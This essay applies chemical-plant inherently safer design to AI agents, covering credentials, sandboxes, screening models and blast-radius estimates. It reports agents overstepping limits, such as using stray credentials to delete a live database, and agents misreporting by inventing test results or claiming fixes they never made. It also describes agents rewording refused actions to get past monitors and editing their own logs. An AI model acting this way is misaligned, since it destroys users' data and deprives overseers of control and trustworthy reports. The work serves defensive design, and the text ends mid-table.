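# Limiting effects, preventing knock-on failures, tolerating error and showing status: inherently safer design applied to AI agents

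## The four principles and where they come from

Inherently safer design means removing or shrinking a hazard so that safety depends less on added equipment or on people acting correctly. The approach developed in the chemical industry in the 1970s, and its best-known advocate was Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and senior safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain. Kletz is most often quoted on keeping hazards out of a plant, but four of his less quoted principles concern what happens once something has gone wrong: limit the effects, stop one failure from causing others, tolerate misuse, and make the state of the plant clear. Designers can also apply them to AI agents, which are language models that act on files, accounts and other systems through software tools.

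### Flixborough and the case for avoiding hazards

On Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion wrecked the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in North Lincolnshire. It killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 more, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The toll would have been higher on a weekday, when people would have been in the main office block.

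The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in six reactors connected in a row, at 155°C and 8.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. In March 1974 staff found a crack about two metres long in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a bent pipe, which had a flexible bellows at each end and rested on scaffolding. Turney recounts in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that they drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor and had the plant ready to restart four days after deciding to build the pipe. Later calculations showed that the bellows would probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, but the relief valve, which was meant to protect the plant from high pressure, opened only at 11.0 bar.

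On 1 June the connection gave way and 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped. The liquid was 75°C above its boiling point in open air, so it turned to vapour at once. The cloud reached a fired heater and exploded. Engineers still disagree about why the pipe failed that day. HSE accepts that a fire on a nearby pipe may have caused the failure, while others suspect that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and flashed into steam.

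The official inquiry blamed the bypass, a bad modification to what it considered a well-designed plant. Kletz was more interested in how much liquid the plant held. *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that plants of this type hold large stocks of hot liquid because each pass through the reactors converts only a little of it. The rest goes round again and gets "a series of 'free rides'", which makes the process inefficient as well as dangerous. A properly engineered pipe might have prevented this leak, but a smaller stock of cyclohexane would have reduced the harm from any leak, whichever account of the pipe's failure is right.

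Kletz made the general case in a 1977 lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry, "What you don't have, can't leak". He questioned the need to store large quantities of flammable and toxic materials and to use such high temperatures and pressures. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the lecture as the first full statement of the philosophy. Kletz first called it "intrinsically safer", but changed the word to "inherently" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for a class of equipment. The 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, gave the argument more force. The gas that leaked, methyl isocyanate, was an intermediate product that was convenient but not essential to store, and many companies afterwards cut their own stocks of such materials.

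### The list and its extension

Kletz's list begins with intensification, which means using so little of a hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it leaks. The second principle is substitution, which means using a safer material instead. One of Kletz's examples is a helium purifier with a cold carbon bed, which can explode if the helium carries too much oxygen. Silica gel purifies helium less efficiently but cannot burn. The third is attenuation, which means keeping the hazardous material but using it in a milder form. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes a plant that changed from pure ammonia to a 28 percent solution in water, which shortened the reach of a dangerous vapour cloud by a factor of up to ten. The fourth is limitation of effects. The fifth is simplification, which means leaving out unnecessary equipment and procedures, because equipment can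 break and people can get procedures wrong.

Kletz presented the extension in a 1987 lecture, a decade after the first, then published it as a paper in 1989 and made it the theme of a 1991 book, *Plant Design for Safety: A User-Friendly Approach*. He borrowed "user-friendly" from computing to describe a plant that tolerates lapses by operators and maintenance workers. He reasoned that designers can go back over their drawings, but these workers get no second chance and cannot perform perfectly all day, every day.

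Five further principles follow from this. A friendly plant avoids knock-on effects, makes incorrect assembly impossible, makes its status clear, tolerates misuse and is easy to control. Two of these need only an example here. On incorrect assembly, the ExxonMobil engineers Kelly Keim and Scott Ostrowski describe a station that supplied water, steam, nitrogen and air through similar hoses (*Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*, Chemical Processing, 2015). They gave each line its own type of connector, so that a worker could hardly attach the wrong hose. Kletz's example of easy control is using carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid to adjust the acidity of drinking water. Nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas does not dissolve.

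Limitation of effects has a slightly different standing from the other three principles. *Process Plants* (Kletz and Amyotte, 2010), the later handbook that grew out of these writings, gives it its own chapter and counts it, along with intensification, substitution and attenuation, as inherently safer design proper. Knock-on effects, clear status and tolerance of misuse share a chapter called "Other Ways of Making Plants Friendlier". These three make a plant more forgiving but may leave the hazard in place.

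### Why the later principles are less known

Engineers today mostly learn a shorter list: minimize, substitute, moderate, simplify. It comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which wanted plainer words than Kletz's. Minimize replaced his term intensification, and moderate replaced attenuation. Kletz's 1984 account listed four basic strategies, the fourth being limitation of effects. The CCPS list put simplify fourth instead and included limitation of effects under another term.

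Limiting effects has never had a settled place in inherently safer design. Downes, Prior and colleagues (2020) treat it as part of "moderate" in *Incorporating Inherently Safer Technology into a Corporate Risk Management Program*, an account of practice at Honeywell. CCPS's *Guidelines for Inherently Safer Chemical Processes* (2020) have a short section on it under "minimize", but place dikes and the segregation of equipment under "moderate". Making status clear is now part of one subsection of "simplify". Tolerance of error also falls under "simplify" in the Honeywell scheme. Knock-on effects have no heading.

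Limitation of effects was already being overlooked before the four words became standard. In the early 1990s Mansfield and Cassidy, in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, reported on a study for the British regulator and listed Kletz's routes to a safer plant as intensification, substitution, attenuation and simplification. They had also interviewed chemical and nuclear companies, and found that safety specialists knew Kletz's ideas but the managers, designers and chemists who could have used them did not. A list of four short verbs was a sensible remedy for that, but its drawback is that some good fixes found in practice fit none of the four.

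In their Chemical Processing article, Keim and Ostrowski describe a fix that they could not put under any of the four words. Workers who shut off a large pump for repair had to padlock its switch, but they kept putting the padlock through a loop on the cabinet door, where it did nothing. They continued despite training, a sign showing the right place and a second sign on the wrong place. Then someone sawed off the loop. This fix resembles making incorrect assembly impossible, which is on Kletz's longer list.

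### The four principles defined

Limitation of effects means designing a system so that a failure can do only limited damage. One example in Kletz's table of friendly and unfriendly equipment is the spiral-wound gasket. A gasket seals a pipe joint, and if the bolts work loose, a spiral-wound one leaks far more slowly than one made of fibre sheet. Another example is the small, deep dike, a wall around a storage tank that catches spills. Liquid in a small, deep dike has less surface than the same liquid in a wide, shallow one, so it gives off less vapour, and a fire on it is smaller. Kletz insisted that the designer should limit effects "not by adding something on" but by changing the conditions of the reaction or the energy available to it.

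A Honeywell reactor meets that standard better than a dike does. Its reaction could run away, heating itself faster than anyone could cool it. The designers fed the reactor from vessels too small to hold enough material for a runaway to exceed the pressure the reactor could withstand. Downes and colleagues explain that it therefore needed no automatic temperature cut-out. Many years later, the site considered bypassing the small vessels to save labour. Nobody remembered what they were for, and the plant's documents did not explain it, but a safety review worked out the reason in time.

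The second principle is to prevent knock-on effects by designing the system so that one failure doesn't cause others. Keim and Ostrowski's example is a silo that could hold 80,000 pounds of aluminium chloride, a powder that reacts violently with water and gives off toxic gas. Nitrogen leaving the silo passed through a tower where a water spray cleaned it. If the tower's drain blocked, water would fill the tower, back up the line and reach the powder. The usual solution would have been level sensors, alarms and an automatic shut-off. The engineers instead put an open funnel in the water supply, well below the top of the silo, so that if the drain blocked, water would spill out of the funnel onto the ground. The funnel cost far less than the instruments would have, and it too fitted none of the four words.

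Tolerance is the ability of a system to withstand mistakes in its use, installation or upkeep without serious harm. It does not mean permitting malicious use, although Kletz's phrase "tolerance of misuse" can give that impression. At the same plant, the powder often clogged a pipe, and operators blew it clear with nitrogen at 140 pounds per square inch. If someone left a certain valve open, the gas could burst a safety disc on a feed vessel and scatter powder over several acres. The engineers reduced the nitrogen within reach of a hose to 75 pounds per square inch, well below the disc's bursting pressure, so that leaving the valve open would not burst the disc. Operators could still get around this protection. After several hours of failing to clear a clog, one operator joined two hoses to reach the higher-pressure nitrogen further away.

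Clear status means that people can see the actual state of a system at a glance, without having to infer it. Kletz's example is a translucent plastic storage tank, suitable for liquids that do not burn, which lets the operator see the level directly. A working gauge on an opaque tank gives the same information, but a broken one may show a believable wrong level, and the operator may act on it.

### Four kinds of safeguard

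Engineers also sort safeguards by what has to happen for them to work. Kletz illustrates three kinds with fire. A water spray is active, since someone or something must turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive. It works by being in place, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherent solution removes the possibility of fire by using a material that does not burn. The fourth kind, procedural, depends on people following rules. Hendershot's example is an operator trained to shut off the feeds and cool a reactor when it passes 75°C.

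In general, an inherent safeguard removes or shrinks the hazard, a passive one is a fixed barrier, an active one is a device that must operate, and a procedural one is a rule that people must follow. This is usually also their order from most to least reliable, although Hendershot allows for exceptions and expects most real systems to need a mixture. The National Research Council observes that inherent design can also limit effects by putting an absolute upper bound on the worst release, because material that is not on the site cannot escape from it.

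The definitions don't always separate the kinds cleanly. In 2008 a vessel exploded at an insecticide plant in West Virginia and killed two people. A nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, survived because a shield protected it from debris and water cannons kept it cool. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, credit this to inherent safety considerations in the design. By Kletz's test, the shield was passive, the cannons were active, and the inherent choice would have been not to keep the chemical there. Dikes are also hard to classify. The National Research Council uses the dike as its standard example of a passive safeguard, while Kletz's table lists small, deep dikes under limitation of effects. Both classifications are reasonable, since a dike is an added barrier and its shape determines how far a spill can spread.

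A design is also safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Hendershot gives the example of a plant that replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide. This removes the solvent's fire risk, but the new process needs high temperature and pressure, which are also hazards.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. The model by itself only produces text, and a program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The harness gives the model a customer's message and a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that sends a payment. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and gives details such as an order number and an amount. The harness checks the call against the permissions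 the designers set, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text the model processes next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. To send money, the harness also needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. The payment system will accept any request that carries a valid credential, up to any limit the shop has set on it, even if the customer was not owed a refund.

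## Which AI safeguards are built in and which are added on

Kletz's advice to limit the energy available instead of adding equipment also applies to AI agents. An agent's closest equivalent to energy is its access to money, records and systems. A shop worried about its refund agent can reduce that access, or it can leave the access unchanged and add a check, such as a second model that examines each payment before it goes through.

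### A test for AI safeguards

One question separates the two approaches. Does the safeguard still hold if no device operates, nobody is watching and the model behaves badly?

The conditions about devices and watching come from older engineering, where designers prefer protection that needs no pump, valve or operator when something goes wrong. Kletz gives the example of a nuclear reactor, which keeps producing heat after it shuts down, usually about 6 percent of its full output. At Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, the core sat only a little below the steam generator and loops in the pipes trapped steam, so water could not circulate without pumps. Later designs changed the layout so that water circulates on its own as hot water rises and cooler water sinks. This circulation alone can remove heat equal to 25 percent of full output.

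Only the condition about the model is new. A model may behave badly because it misreads a task, because someone has planted instructions in a document it processes, or because training gave it aims that nobody intended. The cause doesn't matter for the test. The designer assumes that the model may behave badly, just as the reactor's designer assumes that the pumps may stop.

"No device operates" needs a narrower meaning in software, because running code enforces almost every restriction. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who did much to establish the study of safety in software-controlled systems, says in her lecture slides *Basic Design for Safety Principles* that an active safeguard depends on something detecting a dangerous condition and correcting it. In the table below, "device" therefore means something that has to check an action and respond to it.

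| Safeguard | Holds if no device operates? | Holds if nobody is watching? | Holds if the model behaves badly? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credential never issued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inherent |
| A read-only copy of data | Yes | Yes | Yes, against damage to the original | Inherent against damage, no help against leaks |
| A spending cap enforced by the bank | No, the bank must check each payment | Yes | Yes | Active, but close to inherent |
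| A sandbox | Yes | Yes | Only if the enclosure has no gaps | Passive |
| A model that screens actions | No | Yes | Only if it recognises the bad action | Active |
| Human approval | No, the harness must hold the action back | No | Only if the person spots the bad action | Procedural |
| An instruction in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Procedural |

### The disputed cases

Withholding a credential is the clearest example of a built-in safeguard. If the refund agent has no key to the shop's main account, it cannot send money from that account, whatever text the model produces. The payment system still has to refuse requests without a key, but it refuses them from everyone and does not have to judge whether a particular request is bad. The safeguard works only if the agent cannot get the key elsewhere, since leaving a key in a file the agent can read has the same effect as issuing it.

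A read-only copy prevents the agent from altering or deleting the original records, but the agent can still disclose what the copy contains if it has any way of sending text outside. Removing customers' names and addresses from the copy would reduce that hazard.

The bank's cap is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, it is an active safeguard, because the bank's software must compare each payment with the limit. However, the comparison is simple arithmetic, the agent cannot access the system that runs it, and no money moves if that system goes down. A prepaid account that holds only one day's refunds would set the same kind of bound without relying on a limit check. Such an account resembles Honeywell's small feed vessels, which could not hold enough material for a dangerous runaway.

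Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Safe Design* (2006) that in inherently safe design, hazards are "excluded rather than just enclosed", so engineers prefer a less dangerous substance to a dangerous one in a sealed process. A sandbox encloses hazards, though people often describe it as removing them, because it confines the agent without changing its abilities. But a designer can also exclude some hazards by choosing what to put in the sandbox. If it contains only test files and no credentials, some hazards are absent, and the sandbox has to contain only the rest.

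A screening model is an active safeguard, because it has to recognise a bad action before it can stop it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an article about how developers should argue that advanced AI is safe enough, places such guardrails under risk reduction, the step for hazards that developers cannot remove. Leveson warns that monitors are difficult to make independent, because the same wrong assumption may shape both the monitor and what it monitors. Two language models trained on similar text could well share such an assumption, so an action that one wrongly treats as harmless may also get past the other.

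Human approval combines a device with a procedure. For example, the harness holds back a payment and a person decides whether to release it. If nobody answers, the payment isn't made, which is a safe way to fail. The safeguard is weak when the person approves payments without checking them. Dobbe's 2022 chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* cites a warning that human oversight can become "rubber stamping", with frontline staff taking the blame for failures they could hardly have controlled.

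The instruction in the prompt meets two of the three conditions, since nothing else has to operate and nobody has to watch. It fails the third completely because it works only if the model complies. Plant procedures are better in this respect because they are addressed to the operators rather than the chemicals.

Hendershot discussed such disputes in 2012 in CEP, the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. His example is a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, which some engineers would call inherently safer and others passive. He regards the four kinds as regions of a spectrum and thinks that if the design is appropriate, "it does not really matter what you call it". He is right about the label, since a shop can use the bank's cap without deciding whether it is active or passive. The answers in the middle columns are more useful than the label because they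 show what has to go wrong before the safeguard fails.

Safeguards low on the spectrum can still be useful. Hansson recalls that the *Titanic* had a hull divided into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. He concludes that better early barriers never justify weaker later ones, because the calculation that makes the later ones look unnecessary may be wrong. A shop that withholds most credentials from its agent still has reason to screen the payments the agent can make.

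### Earlier transfers of engineering safety to AI

Before AI agents were common, researchers who applied safety engineering to AI mostly used a scheme from Möller and Hansson (2008) rather than Kletz's. Their paper, *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Safety reserves make a structure stronger than its expected load requires, as in a bridge designed for twice the maximum load. A safe-fail system stays safe when it stops working, as a fuse does. Procedural safeguards include training and audits.

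Judged by its headings, the scheme covers much of Kletz's list. Inherently safe design includes his advice to use less of a hazardous material or substitute a safer one, safe fail is close to limitation of effects, and safety reserves partly resemble tolerance. No heading corresponds to avoiding knock-on effects or making status clear.

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the four categories to machine learning models that make consequential predictions, for instance in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Training normally minimises a model's average error over a set of examples. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) points out that a low average error may give little protection when new cases differ from the examples, or when the model makes only a few predictions and each one matters.

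His version of a safety reserve addresses this. In it, θ stands for what the designer doesn't know, such as which kinds of patient the model will be used on. R(h, θ) is the expected loss from using model h in that situation, and R₀(θ) is the loss from the best model the designer could have chosen knowing θ. The designer picks h to keep the largest value of R(h, θ) − R₀(θ) small across all the possibilities. This protects against the worst case but makes the average result somewhat worse.

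Varshney proposed making machine learning inherently safe by using models that people can interpret and leaving out features that do not cause the outcome. Designers could then find and remove quirks of the training data before they did harm. He compared this to an airship that contains no hydrogen. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), adds that explaining a complex model afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Today's large language models do not meet this standard. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins.

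In Varshney's scheme, "safe fail" means that a model declines to predict when it is unsure and a person takes over. Many classifiers treat a case as uncertain when it lies near the boundary between two answers, but Varshney noted that distance from the boundary is a poor guide to certainty where the training data contained few or no examples. He therefore recommended that a person always examine rare combinations of features. His procedural safeguards include software that guides and warns its users, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

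The scheme's main omission, compared with Kletz's list, is any way to limit the damage from a confident wrong answer or stop it from spreading. Interpretability is related to clear status, but it concerns how a model reaches decisions, not what state a system is in. These gaps were reasonable for models whose output was a score for somebody else to act on. An agent's harness carries out the model's output, so designers can also look for inherent safety in the harness. For example, they can withhold a credential from a model without understanding its inner workings.

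*Safe Design Principles*, part of the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, applies more directly to agents. It lists eight principles: redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege, fail-safes, antifragility, negative feedback mechanisms, transparency and defense in depth. Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires, is the nearest equivalent to limitation of effects. Separation of duties also limits effects, by dividing control so that no single agent can misuse the whole system. Transparency overlaps with clear status.

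Substitution and simplification are missing from the eight, and neither tolerating mistakes nor preventing knock-on effects has its own entry. Redundancy and defense in depth work against simplification because both add parts. They may still be worth having, but Leveson's slides include a warning that the more complex a design is, the more likely its protective equipment is to introduce errors or hazards.

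More recent work has not settled on one list. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends robustness, partly because engineers then don't have to predict exactly how people will use a system. One of its examples is leaving a safety margin when choosing a chatbot's training data, to reduce the risk of copyright violations or poisoned data. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are closer to Kletz. They think it is better to design a system without points of hazard than to control them, and complain that AI research and development neglects this.

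### The system-safety objection

Kroll and colleagues write in the tradition of system safety, which explains accidents by the interactions among equipment, people and organisations. Its supporters object to any table like the one above because, they argue, safety belongs to a whole system and an engineer cannot establish it by grading the parts. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) wants engineers to shift from making components more reliable to enforcing limits on how the system behaves.

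The argument rests on cases where a model's reliability does not determine whether its use is safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two. Accuracy makes facial recognition more harmful when its user wants to persecute the people it identifies. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, yet flights remain safe because pilots receive live measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Dobbe's earlier chapter describes a crime-prediction model whose developers have tried to remove its bias. Police who already over-patrol certain neighbourhoods still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model. Dobbe concludes that designers can build safety into systems but never solely into AI models.

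The best reply is to accept most of this objection. The missing credential, the read-only copy and the bank's cap are all properties of the system around the model, not of the model itself. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives a good example in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, although he uses it to support the system view. He imagines an application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it becomes. Dobbe's weather example supports the same approach, since it shows that a system can be safe with an unreliable part. Leveson also agrees with Kletz that designers should first try to eliminate hazards. She ranks controlling them and reducing the damage lower.

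Part of the objection still holds. Snover then puts the same model in a rural emergency room, where it recommends diagnoses that no doctor checks. Even if this agent held no credentials, worked from a read-only copy of the patients' records and had no tool that changes anything, it could contribute to a death if the staff acted on a wrong diagnosis. The test covers only what an agent can do through its tools, so a designer has to examine separately what people do with the agent's answers.

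### Where the comparison with a plant fails

An AI agent may treat a blocked action as an obstacle to its task and try something else, whereas a chemical such as cyclohexane does not seek another way out when engineers close a leak. In several recent incidents, agents have worked around restrictions. This difference matters most for barriers and checks. A dike with a gap near the top can hold a shallow spill indefinitely, but a small gap in a sandbox is a serious weakness if an agent tries many routes. The failure rate of a screening model also depends partly on what the agent submits to it. A rate measured on ordinary actions may greatly understate how often the model fails when an agent keeps rewording a refused action.

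Unlike the liquid in a tank, which cannot adjust its level gauge, an agent with write access to its own logs can alter the records that people use to judge it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) identifies this as a condition that established security frameworks largely assume is absent. It weakens human approval in particular, because careful review does not help if the agent wrote or edited the record.

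The other difficulty is that an agent's usefulness often comes from the same access that makes it dangerous. The comparison with chemical plants still partly holds, since some chemicals have the same problem. CEP's example is gasoline, which is useful because it burns. By contrast, the Bhopal plant did not need to store methyl isocyanate. An agent's access includes both what it needs and what it doesn't. The refund agent needs some way of paying customers, but it probably doesn't need access to the shop's payroll or last year's orders.

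Separating the two is harder for an agent than for a plant, because an agent's tasks vary and nobody can list in advance everything it will need. One approach splits the agent, so that a trusted component plans the tool calls and another with fewer privileges handles the results. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that this makes agents less useful, and that nobody has yet found a good general way to divide an agent into parts that each have only the privileges they need. Kletz's advice about large stocks of hazardous material still applies to whatever access remains. In a passage that CEP reprints, he complained that designers "accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design" without asking whether it could be smaller, though he did not propose banning large stocks.

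Software limits are also much easier to undo than physical ones. CEP describes an inherently safer feature as one that nobody can defeat without changing the process. Honeywell's site had time for a safety review before anyone bypassed its small feed vessels, but anyone with the right account can raise a spending cap in a minute. Dobbe cites a finding from accident research that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. If an employee finds the refund agent too slow and gives it a broader credential, that removes the most reliable safeguard in the table, and the agent will work better than before until something goes wrong.

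## Working out the worst an agent could do

Before cutting an agent's access, a designer has to work out its blast radius, which is everything the agent could damage, given what it can reach and how far the damage can spread. The designer should estimate this before choosing safeguards, because an estimate that assumes a safeguard works doesn't show what happens when that safeguard fails.

American chemical plants make a similar estimate under an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that requires them to analyse a worst-case release. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* defines the quantity as the most that a single vessel or pipe holds. For toxic gases, the text of the rule on CustomsMobile requires the plant to assume that all of it escapes over ten minutes, unless passive safeguards are in place. Active safeguards don't count towards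 the worst case, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, plants report them only for the "alternative" scenarios that accompany it. The plant doesn't have to say what would cause a toxic release, as EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* explains.

An agent's designer can adopt the same assumptions, except the one about administrative controls. EPA lets plants count these controls, such as a rule to keep a vessel half full, because they have a good record. An instruction in a prompt has no comparable record, so the designer should leave it out of the estimate.

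### Listing what the agent can reach

The first step is to list every credential, tool and data store the agent can reach, including those it could find beyond the tools named in the prompt. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that blast radius depends on what the agent can actually do, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it. An agent that runs commands on someone's computer usually has all of that person's permissions, so any key saved on the machine belongs on the list.

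PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had such a key. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in the company's test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder said that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token covered the whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but it wasn't obvious which kind to choose when creating one. The list should therefore record everything each credential permits,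 regardless of what its owner intended it for.

Agents sometimes use credentials they come across. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, built an artificial shop, planted an administrator's password in one of its tables, and gave agents accounts with limited permissions. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own accounts did not allow. In most trials the agent never saw the password. When the password was seen, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In 288 trials of a task designed to test this behaviour, no agent found the password, but agents guessed at administrator accounts in 127 trials, and the database refused every guess. These were small models running on a laptop, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones, but they are high enough to justify searching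 an agent's environment for stray credentials before it starts work.

### The worst action, and whether anyone can undo it

Next to each item, the designer writes the worst action it allows, whether or not any task calls for it. This takes some knowledge of how the systems are laid out. One of the databases in the same experiment was Valkey, where every connection starts in database 0. The shop's live data was in database 0 and the test data was in database 1. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clear the test data did not switch to database 1, so its command emptied the live database. A designer who had listed the command as "clears test data" would have missed this risk.

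The designer then marks which actions someone can undo. This can depend on how the action is carried out. At Railway, customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API too.

A backup counts only if the agent cannot destroy it along with the original. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as its data, so the company had to work from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the rest from its own backups. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar case at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, where a coding agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later only because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot.

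Databases also differ in what they can undo without preparation. Kaya and colleagues ran the same set of mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite and found that none could reverse a mistake after committing it. Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. Agents destroyed protected rows there in 62 of 432 trials with default settings, and the researchers recovered the rows every time. ClickHouse can restore a deleted table, but by default only for 480 seconds. A "yes" in this column therefore needs a time limit beside it. It may also need a note of what recovery leaves behind, because restoring the shop's data on MySQL and MariaDB did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

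Some actions can't be undone. *Remediation*, by Vanlightly, gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person. A leaked secret can't be taken back either, although the owner of a leaked password can change it.

### Following what depends on each system

The damage may spread to systems that the agent cannot reach itself, so the designer also has to ask what relies on each item. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns this into a sum for agents that repair online services:

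B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

Here a is the action and s is a service it could affect. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1. The term p(s | a) is the probability that the action degrades the service, estimated by simulating the action in a sandbox. The sum covers services up to three links away from the target, because services further away added less than 2 percent of the total degradation in a pilot study.

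Three links may not be enough in another system. Weighting by traffic can also understate a system's importance, since a payroll system that runs once a month has little traffic but matters a great deal on the day it runs. A designer without a simulator can still trace the links and ask the people who run each system what would happen if it stopped or received false data.

The table applies the procedure to an invented version of the refund agent.

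| Within the agent's reach | Worst action | Can the shop undo it? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool, up to €500 per refund | Pays refunds that nobody is owed | Only if customers return the money | Cash for suppliers and wages |
| Order records, with permission to edit | Deletes or falsifies all of them | Yes, from a backup the agent cannot reach | Deliveries, stock and accounts |
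| Email tool | Sends one customer's details to another | No | Customers' privacy |
| Hosting key in a forgotten file | Deletes the database and its backups | Only if the host has another copy | The whole shop |

The forgotten key is the item that a list of official tools would leave out, and it has the worst entry in the table.

### What public reports show about the damage

The largest collection of real cases supports this emphasis on reach and recovery. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from issue pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive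 action.

They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work, refining the definitions as they went. They classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 as weaknesses (no demonstrated harm). The findings on damage use only the 207 incidents and exploits. Each finding also leaves out reports in which the relevant fact was unknown, so the percentages below have different bases, none larger than 207.

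Among reports where the extent of the harm was known, 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on: to system files (15 percent), the user's other files (14 percent) and secrets such as passwords (13 percent). One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory. A designer who assumes that an agent can harm only the contents of the project folder would miss these harms.

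Among reports where the chance of recovery was known, 40 percent described harm that nobody could fully reverse, with total loss in 23 percent and partial loss in 17 percent. Another 29 percent described harm that took substantial effort to reverse, and the remaining 31 percent described harm that was easy to reverse.

Among reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent, and it recognised the harm and apologised in 21 percent. In the other 11 percent it "actively lies", in the study's words. Examples include inventing test results and claiming to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none. A report can hardly show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. Intent matters little for estimating blast radius, though, because in both the 68 and the 11 percent, a team that relied on the agent to report the harm would not have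 been warned.

In the reports, existing guardrails failed, often because an agent could get the same result with another command. The researchers built a filesystem called YoloFS in response.

Zhong and colleagues cannot show how often such harm occurs, because they know how many people reported a problem but not how many times people used these agents without one. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot don't mean that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have had more users, or users more likely to post on GitHub.

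People also choose what to report. Someone who loses a year's work is more likely to write about it than someone who restores a file in ten seconds, so 40 percent may overstate how often the harm is permanent. Silent leaks are probably underreported, because a user who never notices a stolen password can't report it. Users were still unaware of the harm in only 8 percent of the reports where their awareness was known, and those cases came from security researchers.

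Experiments count every trial, so they can give an accident rate, though only for their own conditions. Kaya and colleagues found that, with default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss of protected rows ranged from zero on Cassandra (out of 432 trials) to about 15 percent on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy. Most of the tasks contained deliberate traps, so a company cannot use 15 percent as its own accident rate.

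### Ranking the worst actions

A list of worst actions can be long, and the designer has to decide which to deal with first. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, propose a score for the risk of an action:

R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

The three parts measure confidentiality, irreversibility and cascade scope. Confidentiality is how sensitive the data is. Irreversibility is how hard it is to return the system to its earlier state, and is lowest for reading a file and highest for sending an email or deleting a log. Cascade scope is how far the effects could spread, from a single session to systems that many customers share. In the survey's examples, the overall score is the largest of the three parts and goes up to 1.

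Taking an average instead can reverse the order of two actions. The scores below are invented for the refund agent's shop.

| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Cascade scope | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
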